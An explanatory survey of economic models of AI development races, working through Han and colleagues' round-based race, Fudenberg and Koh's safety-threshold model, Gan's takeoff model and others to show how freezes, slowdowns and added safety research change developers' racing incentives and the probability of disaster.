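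A team in a patent race can also increase its effort without being more reckless, by hiring more researchers while keeping all its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh note that in their AI model, unlike in the patent races, research creates a disaster hazard that all teams share. More effort then brings more danger, so even a small push towards speed matters more.

### Races counted in rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts measure the length of a race in rounds, W, instead of years. A safe team moves at speed 1 and incurs a safety cost, c, each round. An unsafe team avoids this cost and moves at speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds. The first team to finish wins a large prize, B, and teams that finish together share it.

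In each round, two teams also divide a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. An unsafe team may be found out, in which case it earns nothing that round. An always-unsafe team suffers a setback with probability p_r and loses everything it has gained.

The table shows a team's average payoff per round, using the paper's standard values (c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000), a setback probability of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of being found out.

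| Length of race | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51 | 0.84 | 60.9 | 30.8 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 1.005 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In the short race, an unsafe team facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds. Spread over those rounds, the prize is worth 150 per round, and the market adds about 2. The team has a 40 percent chance of keeping it all, so its average payoff is 60.9 per round. Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though each would get 51 if both were safe and only 30.8 if both were unsafe.

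In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing per round. A team that suffers a setback loses mostly market income, and the extra income from being faster does not make up for that risk. Safety now has the higher payoff against either kind of rival.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than assuming that teams work out their best choice in advance. Developers can be always safe, never safe, or conditionally safe, starting out safe and then doing whatever their rival did in the previous round. The study examines which of these strategies spreads.

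### Early and late regimes

The answer depends on how the prize per round, B/W, compares with the market benefit, b. Han and colleagues call a race early when B/W is far above b and late when it is far below.

In the early regime only the prize matters. Two safe teams each get B/2W per round, and two unsafe teams each get (1 − p_r) × s times as much. Safety is better for the teams as a group when this multiple is below 1, which means that

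p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For safe conduct to spread, it has to do better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, which is three times as much, and it also finishes s times faster. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if

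p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two thresholds for the probability of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the group and also spreads. Above 0.78, the same is true of safe development. Between the two, all the teams would be better off developing safely, but unsafe development spreads.

In the late regime, the teams as a group gain nothing from speed, because they are sharing a fixed market. Safe conduct spreads at much lower levels of risk, sometimes even where Han and colleagues calculate that the teams would be better off taking chances. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

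### Which delays make a race longer

The payoffs in this model depend on the number of rounds, not on how long the teams wait between them. A freeze adds no rounds, so it changes nothing, whether or not the teams expect it. The result would be different if teams kept selling their existing products during the freeze and had to keep choosing whether to make them safely. The market would then matter more relative to the prize, as it does in a longer race.

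A delay adds rounds if the technology needs more development steps than everyone thought, or if an accident destroys work that all the teams have to repeat. A slowdown can have the same effect. If market income and safety costs accrue monthly, halving every team's speed doubles both per round and leaves the prize unchanged. For teams that are always safe or always unsafe, this is equivalent to doubling the number of rounds.

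Han and colleagues give conditions that hold for a race of any length. With the standard values and a 10 percent chance of being found out, these conditions produce the following thresholds for the probability of a setback.

| Rounds | Prize per round | Safety better for the group above | Always-safe conduct spreads above | Conditionally safe conduct spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
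| 120 | 83 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Lengthening the race from 100 to 120 rounds makes almost no difference. The prize per round equals the market benefit only at 2,500 rounds, and even then the thresholds have moved only part of the way. If the probability of a setback is 0.6, conditionally safe conduct starts to win out over unsafe conduct at about 2,900 rounds, and always-safe conduct does so at about 22,000. If a round took a week, 100 rounds would last about two years and 2,900 more than fifty, and no plausible chip shortage would lengthen a race that much.

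The crossover comes so late because the prize is 2,500 times the market benefit, and both numbers are invented. A prize of 400 would put the crossover at 100 rounds. Even then, 20 extra rounds would lower the threshold for always-safe conduct only from 0.71 to 0.70. A moderate delay could change which conduct spreads only if the race were already very close to a threshold.

The thresholds also assume that any developer may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. When every developer had the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe conduct became much less common in races of both 100 and 1,000,000 rounds. Changing who competes with whom could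 therefore improve safety more than modestly lengthening the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the model on people, in races averaging nine rounds.

A longer race does less to encourage safety if an unsafe team's setback also ruins its rivals, as a disaster does in most of the other AI models. Han and colleagues also analyse this case. The early thresholds stay the same, since a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has little left to lose. In the late regime, a safe team can lose its market income because of an unsafe team's setback, which removes part of the advantage of being safe. With fully shared setbacks and the same numbers as in the table, the threshold above which always-safe conduct spreads in a very long race rises from 0.56 to 0.70. For conditionally safe conduct, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

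## When safety research continues during the delay

In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in the patent races, the danger stays the same during a freeze, so after a surprise freeze the teams face the same choices as before. Safety researchers, however, could keep working through a freeze, at least on the AI systems that already exist. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They prove when teams will race and when they can hold back. They do not analyse a delay imposed from outside, but the effects of a freeze or a slowdown follow from their equations.

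### A safety threshold that keeps rising

In the model, two teams can each change their speed, between 0 and 1, at any time. If time is measured in years, a team at speed 1 gains one unit of capability a year. The frontier is the capability level of the more capable team. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the teams do. If g is 0.5, the threshold takes two years to rise by one unit, which a team at speed 1 gains in one year.

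The hazard of a disaster depends on D, the frontier's distance above the threshold. At or below the threshold, the hazard is zero. Above it, the hazard may jump to some level, rise gradually with distance, or do both. Fudenberg and Koh assume only that the hazard never falls as the distance grows and never rises at an increasing rate. A disaster permanently ends both teams' profits.

A team that races from the threshold raises D by 1 − g a year. Pacing, or developing at speed g, keeps D at zero and carries no risk. Pausing lowers D by g a year, so a team that pauses above the threshold stays in danger for D/g years.

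In *Racing to Ruin*, their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard comes only from developing the technology, so it ends as soon as both teams stop. Because that model has no rising threshold, a surprise freeze would add no danger during the freeze and leave the later danger unchanged. The teams would resume exactly where they left off. In the September model, a freeze matters because the threshold keeps rising while the teams are stopped.

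### Racing, pacing and the effective hazard

The parameter α (alpha) measures how strongly a team's own capability raises its profit, and β (beta) measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. In several examples, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2 and β to 1. A team then earns 22 percent more if it alone gains 0.1 units of capability, about 10 percent less if only its rival does, and about 11 percent more if both do. The model always assumes that α is larger than β, so equal progress by both teams benefits both, leaving aside the danger.

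A hazard that changes with distance is hard to compare with profits, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much to a team as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the effective hazard also depends on how patient the teams are. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance. With g at 0.5, a year of racing takes the frontier half a unit above the threshold, where the hazard is 3.2 a year. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because the discount rate is 3 a year and the teams give little weight to anything beyond the first few months.

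Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effective hazard determines which kinds of behavior can be equilibria. They focus on strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the current threshold, not on how the teams got there.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
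| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Profits grow at a yearly rate of α − β when both teams race and g(α − β) when both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but exposes the teams to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both teams prefer joint racing. Threats of retaliation then cannot sustain permanent pacing, because a team that always races is guaranteed at least the payoff from joint racing. Its rival cannot get ahead and raise the hazard, and if the rival slows down, the team earns more profit.

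The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. If the leader slows from speed 1 to speed g, its growth falls by (1 − g)α. Its rival's progress reduces its profits as before, so safety is all it gains by slowing. It will slow down only if the hazard is greater than the growth it gives up. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while even as its rival closes in, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

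Between the two cutoffs, both teams would be better off if both paced, but neither will slow down for a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, it receives 0.3396 times its current yearly profit, compared with 0.3448 times if it races from the start.

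These hazards are high. A constant hazard of 0.5 a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 1 means 63 percent. Some forecasts reach this range. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which the probability of losing control of AI is 75 percent over a full-speed takeoff. Gan puts the length of that takeoff at 18 months, which implies an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. At that hazard, with the invented values of α, β and g, both racing and pacing would be equilibria. A different estimate of how profits respond to capability would change the cutoffs.

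The cutoffs are also high because the teams count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the teams counted society's losses too.

A higher hazard, more patient teams and faster safety research each make pacing easier to sustain, or at least no harder. Patience matters only if the hazard rises with distance, because patient teams give more weight to the dangers late in a race. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, which would by itself encourage racing, but it also lets teams that pace grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong. Even so, when the hazard rises in a straight line from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

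The teams can also cooperate by taking turns racing instead of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is possible if the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α. Both teams then get higher payoffs than they would from pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

### How a freeze helps teams that always race

A freeze of T years lowers D by gT. It does not change the capability gap between the teams, α, β, g, the discount rate or how the hazard depends on distance, so the cutoffs do not change either. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff before a surprise freeze, it is still below it afterwards, and teams that were racing keep racing.

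The freeze can still make the teams safer. Suppose both teams are at the threshold, g is 0.5 and the freeze lasts one year. When it ends, the frontier is 0.5 below the threshold. Racing closes that distance at 0.5 a year, so the teams can race for another year before any danger begins. In general, a freeze of T years that starts at the threshold allows gT/(1 − g) years of risk-free racing.

With a constant hazard of 0.4, teams that start at the threshold and gain three units of capability without a delay have a 70 percent chance of disaster on the way. After a one-year freeze, only the last two of their three years of racing are dangerous, so the chance falls to 55 percent, though they reach the same capability a year later. The race in this model never ends, so a disaster will eventually happen, and the freeze postpones it. If development stopped at a fixed level of capability, the freeze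 would lower the total risk.

A freeze that begins above the threshold is less useful, because the hazard continues until the threshold catches up with the frontier. Suppose the frontier is 0.25 above the threshold and the hazard is constant. The first half of a one-year freeze adds six months of danger. By the end, the frontier is 0.25 below the threshold, which gives the teams six months of safe racing. These cancel, so the chance of disaster on the way to any later level of capability is the same as without the freeze. A shorter freeze would raise that chance, and a longer one would lower it. The break-even length is D/g² years, where D is the initial gap and g is the amount the threshold rises each year.

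If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, a freeze can help even if it ends before the threshold catches up, because every later step happens closer to the threshold. Suppose two teams are one unit above the threshold, g is 0.5, and the hazard rises linearly from zero. A one-year freeze adds danger at first, but it lowers the total danger if the teams would otherwise race for more than another year and a half.

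### How a freeze can turn racing into pausing

In the pacing equilibrium, what tied teams do depends on where they are relative to the threshold. Below the threshold they race up to it, and at the threshold they pace. Slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. But if they are more than a certain distance above it, they race, because waiting would mean a long period without growth while the danger continued.

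A freeze can bring the teams back within that distance. If they are above the threshold when the freeze begins, they will pause afterwards as long as the freeze lasts at least the excess distance divided by g. The table gives an example that uses a constant hazard, a g of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 a year, as in several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Two tied teams start 0.25 above the threshold, so safety research needs six months to catch up.

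| Hazard | Equilibria | Longest wait the teams accept when pacing | Freeze needed to make them pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None | No freeze is long enough |
| 0.75 | Racing and pacing | 1 month | 5 months |
| 1.25 | Pacing | 2.3 months | 3.7 months |

At a hazard of 0.75, the teams will wait only about a month for safety research, so the freeze has to cover the first five of the six months. After it ends, they pause for the last month by choice and then pace. The chance of disaster during the six months is 31 percent, the same as if they had raced. If they avoid disaster in that time, the risk then falls to zero, whereas racing would have continued to carry a 53 percent chance of disaster each year. The freeze therefore benefits these teams much more than it benefits teams that always race.

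A five-month freeze has this effect only if the teams are already following the pacing equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.75, racing at all times is also an equilibrium, and teams that expect each other to race will do so at any distance from the threshold. The freeze makes pacing possible where the teams were previously too far ahead of safety, but the model does not imply that they will choose it. Pacing from the threshold is worth 10 percent more to each team than racing, so both have a reason to try it, but neither can secure that gain alone.

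The table also covers only tied teams. When a leader pauses voluntarily, its rival keeps working and catches up, so both the distance and the capability gap shrink. A freeze stops the rival too, so the leader stays just as far ahead. At a hazard of 0.75, a leader at the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is no more than about 0.13, or seven weeks of full-speed work. With a longer lead, it prefers to race forever, however long the freeze lasts.

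### A freeze that the teams expect

In patent-race models, teams work harder before a freeze they expect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams that are racing are already at the maximum speed of 1, but an approaching freeze gives teams that are pacing a reason to speed up. Any capability they reach beforehand will earn profits throughout the freeze, while the rising threshold makes that capability safe.

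In the example where the hazard rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance, there is no jump at the threshold. Suppose two teams are pacing and know that a one-year freeze will begin in five weeks. If one of them races until then, it enters the freeze 0.05 above the threshold. Its profit during the freeze is about 5 percent higher even if its rival also races, and about 10 percent higher if its rival does not. The frontier is above the threshold for roughly ten weeks in total, with a 3 percent chance of disaster. The team gains enough from racing to accept this risk, so pacing ends shortly before the freeze.

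If the hazard jumped as soon as the frontier crossed the threshold, even a short sprint would be dangerous, and the teams might keep pacing themselves. So whether advance warning of a freeze makes the danger arrive sooner depends on how dangerous the first small step past the threshold is.

### Slowing capability and safety together

Now suppose a shock permanently lowers every speed, including that of safety research, to a fraction k of its former value. Measured in steps of progress, the race is the same as before, except that the discount rate r and the hazard are both divided by k. The threshold still rises by g per step, so the cutoffs do not change.

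If the hazard is constant, slowing every competitor equally favours pacing. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, a hazard of 0.4 per step is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Slowing everyone to 70 percent of the old speed raises the hazard per step to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing. Any speed at or below 80 percent of the old one has the same effect. Racing at all times stops being an equilibrium only below 40 percent.

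In calendar time, the hazard is still 0.4 a year, but the extra growth from racing has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35 a year, so the teams now lose more from the danger than they gain from speed.

If the teams keep racing, the slowdown makes them less safe, because they spend longer above the threshold for each gain in capability. Slowing to 70 percent speed increases the time needed to gain one unit above the threshold from a year to about 17 months, and raises the chance of disaster during that time from 33 to 44 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only state hazard, the danger of having a system in use, so a slowdown looks worse for racing teams than it would if much of the danger came from training stronger systems.

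When the hazard rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold, the effect on the teams' conduct is ambiguous. Each step still carries more danger, which favours pacing. But the teams also discount each step more heavily, which favours racing, because most of the danger comes late and they now care less about later steps.

Either effect can be larger, and in these examples the net change is small. With a discount rate of 3 a year and a hazard that rises by 6.4 per unit of distance, halving all speeds raises the effective hazard from 0.90 to 0.95. If the hazard rises by only 2.95 per unit, halving all speeds lowers the effective hazard from 0.507 to 0.497, just below the lower cutoff, so the slowdown would rule out pacing that had been possible before.

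### When the shock hits safety research harder

A real shock might not slow capability and safety equally. If the hazard is constant, only the gap between the top speed of capability and the speed of safety matters. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (α − β) times this gap, and racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most α times the gap. The table applies these conditions to a hazard of 0.4, again with α = 2 and β = 1.

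| What slows down | Top speed of capability | Speed of safety | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing |
| Both, to 70 percent | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | Racing and pacing |
| Capability only, to 70 percent | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing (only just) and pacing |
| Capability to 70 percent, safety to 50 percent | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Racing |
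| Safety only, to 70 percent | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.3 | Racing |

When capability research slows to 70 percent of its original speed, pacing is possible only if safety research keeps at least 60 percent of its original speed. A shock that doesn't slow safety research helps far more. If the speed of safety research stays at 0.5, any further cut in the top speed of capability research would end the racing equilibrium. If that top speed fell below 0.5, racing teams at the threshold could not get ahead of safety research.

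Likewise, if a freeze stops safety research along with capability, the threshold does not rise and the teams come out no safer than they went in. Teams that started above the threshold are also in danger throughout the freeze. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about whole economies in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that once a risky technology exists, standing still is not perfectly safe, and technological progress can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner. The rate of growth that minimises risk is therefore usually above zero.

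The cause of the delay determines whether safety research would slow down. A freeze that stops capability research but leaves the teams with their computers could speed up safety research by freeing compute for it, while a chip shortage would leave no idle compute. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Moving a tenth of the idle capability compute to safety during a freeze would double the compute for safety. If safety research has the same diminishing returns that Gan assumes for research in general, its speed would rise by about 41 percent. With g normally at 0.5, a one-year freeze from the threshold would then be followed by about 17 months of risk-free racing instead of 12.

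The value of a freeze may also depend on when it happens. Fudenberg and Koh keep g fixed, but safety researchers need capable systems to study. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the risks of later systems. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that capable AI systems can do safety research themselves, so having more time with them is an advantage.

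If both are right, g rises with capability. An early freeze would then do little for safety. A later one would raise the threshold quickly, but the frontier might already be above it when the freeze begins. Nobody can yet calculate the best time to freeze because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

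## How racing developers respond to added safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams that always race are already at maximum speed, so only teams that have been holding back can respond to a safer starting point by going faster. Economists call this response risk compensation. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *notes on risk compensation* gives the standard example, Peltzman (1975), who argued that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. If AI developers behave the same way, the race after a delay will undo some of the safety gained during it.

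### Three teams in a takeoff

Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of this response. In it, three teams race through a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each team chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share throughout. Safety research always gets 5 percent and the rest goes to serving customers, so a team can become less careful only by going faster.

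Safety research adds 0.086 a month to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard at any capability level by e^(−S). A slower team therefore reaches each dangerous level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there.

A team's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

H is the cumulative hazard, summed over all teams and the whole takeoff, and e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding disaster. T is the month the team finishes, and r is the discount rate. Every team receives B if there is no disaster, and one team also wins a prize, Π, for leading the market. The team's chance of winning it, p, is its e^(−κT) divided by the sum of e^(−κT) over all teams, where κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters.

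These odds depend only on differences between finishing dates, so an equal delay does not change them. The delay lowers the discount factor by the same proportion whatever research share the team chooses, so finishing a month before the others is worth as much as before, relative to the rest of the payoff. If safety research also stopped during the delay, the later hazard would be unchanged and the delay would be neutral. With Gan's figures, a 12-month delay of this kind would raise the probability of disaster only from 75 to 76 percent, and the increase would come from the extra year with the first, least dangerous system.

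### The racing hurdle

Suppose the three teams are level and one of them speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 to 35 percent. The prize is three times as large as B in Gan's calibration, so this adds about 2.5 percent to the team's expected reward. Receiving everything a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent. With N teams, the total gain is

r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

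where π is the prize's share of all the rewards, here one half.

The cost of speeding up is the added hazard. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when all the teams take one month longer. If only one team takes longer, the hazard falls by V/N, because each team's systems contribute an equal part of the danger. A team stops speeding up when this cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

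V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. With three teams, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and κ at 0.075, it is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A team will accept another month of delay only if V is at least that high, meaning that a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by 0.083 or more. (The hurdle is higher still with more teams.)

If a common rule set one research share for every team, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25 percent. The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent, 33 times as high. The common rule's hurdle is lower because the teams would all finish together, so none could improve its chance of the prize, and because the rule would reflect the whole hazard instead of a third of it.

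When teams spend half their compute on capability research, V equals the hurdle of 8.3 percent, because Gan chose κ so that racing teams would settle at that share. The knowledge gained in an extra month removes 10.8 percent, but the longer exposure adds back 2.6 percent.

### A 12-month freeze

Gan does not calculate how racing teams would respond to a freeze, but the paper's figures are enough to do so. Suppose a freeze stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff while safety research continues. Suppose also that the compute supply stays fixed during the freeze, although it keeps growing in the main version of the model.

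Without the freeze, cumulative hazard is 1.39, which gives a 75 percent probability of disaster. Twelve months of safety research add 1.03 to the stock of knowledge and multiply all later hazard by about 0.36. If the speed did not change, cumulative hazard during the takeoff would fall to 0.49. The freeze itself would add 0.02, for a total of 0.51 and a 40 percent probability of disaster.

But the teams would not keep their old speed. The freeze changes none of the quantities in the hurdle, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent, while V at the 50 percent share falls from 8.3 to 2.9 percent. Slowing down now removes too little danger to be worth a month, so every team speeds up. Even at the highest possible research share, 95 percent of compute, V is only about 3.3 percent, so the teams cannot reach a new balance and all three end up at that limit.

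| Situation | Research share | Takeoff ends | Cumulative hazard | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 50% | Month 18 | 1.39 | 75% |
| Freeze, old speed | 50% | Month 30 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Freeze, teams respond | 95% | Month 26.6 | 0.62 | 46% |

The faster race gives back 6 of the 35 percentage points gained and 3.4 of the 12 months. (Leaving out the danger during the freeze itself, the last two probabilities are 39 and 45 percent.)

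Gan assumed the fall from 75 to 40 percent when calibrating the model. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which 40 percent was a judgement about a system of outside assessors and government risk limits. Gan applied that 40 percent to a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match it. Only the rise from 40 to 46 percent comes from the race.

The teams' response depends less on the starting level of danger. Gan also calibrates the model to a 25 percent probability of disaster at full speed. The same freeze would lower that probability to 10 percent if the teams kept their old speed and to 12 percent if they adjusted it.

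### Shorter freezes can backfire

Repeating the calculation for shorter freezes gives a less reassuring result.

| Length of freeze | Probability of disaster at old speed | Research share teams choose | Probability after teams respond | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% | Month 18 |
| 1 month | 72% | about 79% | 77% | Month 16.6 |
| 3 months | 66% | 95% | 73% | Month 17.6 |
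| 6 months | 57% | 95% | 64% | Month 20.6 |
| 12 months | 40% | 95% | 46% | Month 26.6 |

A freeze shorter than about ten weeks makes disaster more likely, and one shorter than about three and a half months makes the AI arrive sooner than it would with no freeze.

This happens because V changes little with speed. Before any freeze, V is 8.3 percent at a research share of 50 percent, 8.9 percent at 75 percent and about 9.2 percent at 95 percent. A freeze of about six weeks lowers all these values by roughly a tenth, enough to put V below the hurdle at every speed. Once the teams reach the limit, they cannot speed up further, so each additional month of safety research reduces the risk.

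These results probably exaggerate what real companies would do. A team that spends 95 percent of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety has none left to serve customers. Gan's payoffs leave out customer income, but companies that need it to pay for their chips could not devote that much compute to research. If they could raise their research share only to 75 percent, the probability of disaster after a 12-month freeze would be 44 percent.

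The results also depend on the fixed safety share. Compute allocated to customers is worth nothing to a team in this model, so a team that could choose its safety share would move all of that compute into safety research. Gan instead imposes higher shares on every team. At 25 percent, racing teams spend all their remaining compute on capability research, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 54 percent. Real teams could also cut safety work after a freeze, which the model does not allow.

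### More productive safety research

The closest result in Gan's own paper concerns the safety yield, the amount of knowledge a month of safety research produces. If teams kept their old speed, raising the yield by a quarter would lower the probability of disaster from 75 to 63 percent. But racing teams speed up, increasing their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. It cancels 17 percent of the reduction from the 12-month freeze, 39 percent from the six-month freeze and more than 100 percent from the one-month freeze.

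A higher yield and a freeze affect the incentive to hurry differently. With a higher yield, teams learn more from each month of delay, so they still have a good reason to take their time. A 10 percent higher yield lowers V at the 50 percent share by only 2 percent, whereas a freeze lowers V as much as it lowers the later hazard. But teams gain the knowledge from a freeze before the race restarts, so they cannot lose it by hurrying. A team that finishes early does miss some of the benefit of a higher yield, because that benefit arrives only as the months pass.

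Competition makes teams faster, but they would respond to added safety even without competition. When the yield rises by a quarter, the best common rule also allows more research, though research's share of compute rises only from 0.06 to 0.22 percent. The probability of disaster then falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

### Developers who were holding back

The model in *notes on risk compensation* has only one developer. Other people do an amount w of safety work, and the developer then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/w). If there is no disaster, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a disaster. The developer does best by choosing C = w − k, or by deploying no AI if w is less than k.

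If k is 1 and the amount of safety work, w, is 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 61 percent. If w doubles to 4, the developer triples capability to 3, and the chance falls to 47 percent. If k is 0, the chance is always 37 percent, however much safety work others do. These numbers depend on the essay's formula for risk, which was chosen for simplicity.

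The effect occurs only if a developer was holding back out of concern for safety. A developer that was already deploying the most capable system it could build cannot compensate, so more safety work makes its system safer. The essay's author thought that safety concerns were not yet holding AI developers back much, but might do so once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. If companies began to pace themselves, as several executives proposed in 2026, a delay that made AI safer could lead them to stop holding back.

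In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find risk compensation in a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Waiting can help because knowledge grows over time, and a state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk.

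In one of their examples, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. What the states do depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state tries to use it:

- Above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, unless it masters the technology. If the other catches up first, both deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys the weaker version straight away. If the other state catches up, both deploy the most powerful version.
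- Below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version immediately.

Stafford and colleagues plot the total probability that the race ends in disaster, and the figures here are calculated from their parameters. If safety research cuts the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 percent, the total probability of disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent, because both states stop waiting. Further improvements lower the total, but it is still about 5 percent even as the risk per attempt approaches 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows.

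Making the most powerful version safer can raise the total risk only if a weaker version is safe and effective enough to be a real alternative. Stafford and colleagues prove this result for evenly matched states, and their numerical calculations show the same pattern when one state is ahead. They also assume that the states coordinate on the least dangerous equilibrium. When enmity is high, states are more likely to deploy the most powerful version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk.

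The model doesn't include a freeze, but safety research during one could lower the risk per attempt in the same way. A short freeze might then make the technology just safe enough for cautious states to use, while a much longer one might let them master it.

### When a shared disaster does not deter anyone

So far, added safety has made teams less cautious because fear of disaster was slowing them down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which that fear has no effect on the decision to go first. Two players can each deploy an AI worth A at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability q, and otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

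- going first: qA − (1 − q)D − I
- going second: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever A is greater than I/q, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if A is greater than (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though their expected payoff is negative.

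Suppose deployment costs 10, disaster costs each player 100, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe. A player prefers to go first if the AI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than 120. At a value of 60, the expected payoff is −30 for going first and −50 for going second, so both players want to go first. Doubling the cost of disaster raises the 120 threshold to 220 but leaves the 20 threshold unchanged.

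The cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy an equally risky AI when the player does not. If both could hold back and receive zero, neither would choose a payoff of −30. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

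For the loss from a disaster to cancel out, it must also be the same for a player whoever causes the disaster. If a regulator fined only the player that deployed an unsafe AI, the fine would not cancel out. The loss also doesn't cancel out if a player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, but in that case it adds to the pressure to deploy. In the example, a player that put its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 30 percent would want to go first even if the AI were worth nothing, because going first would be worth −60 and going second −70.

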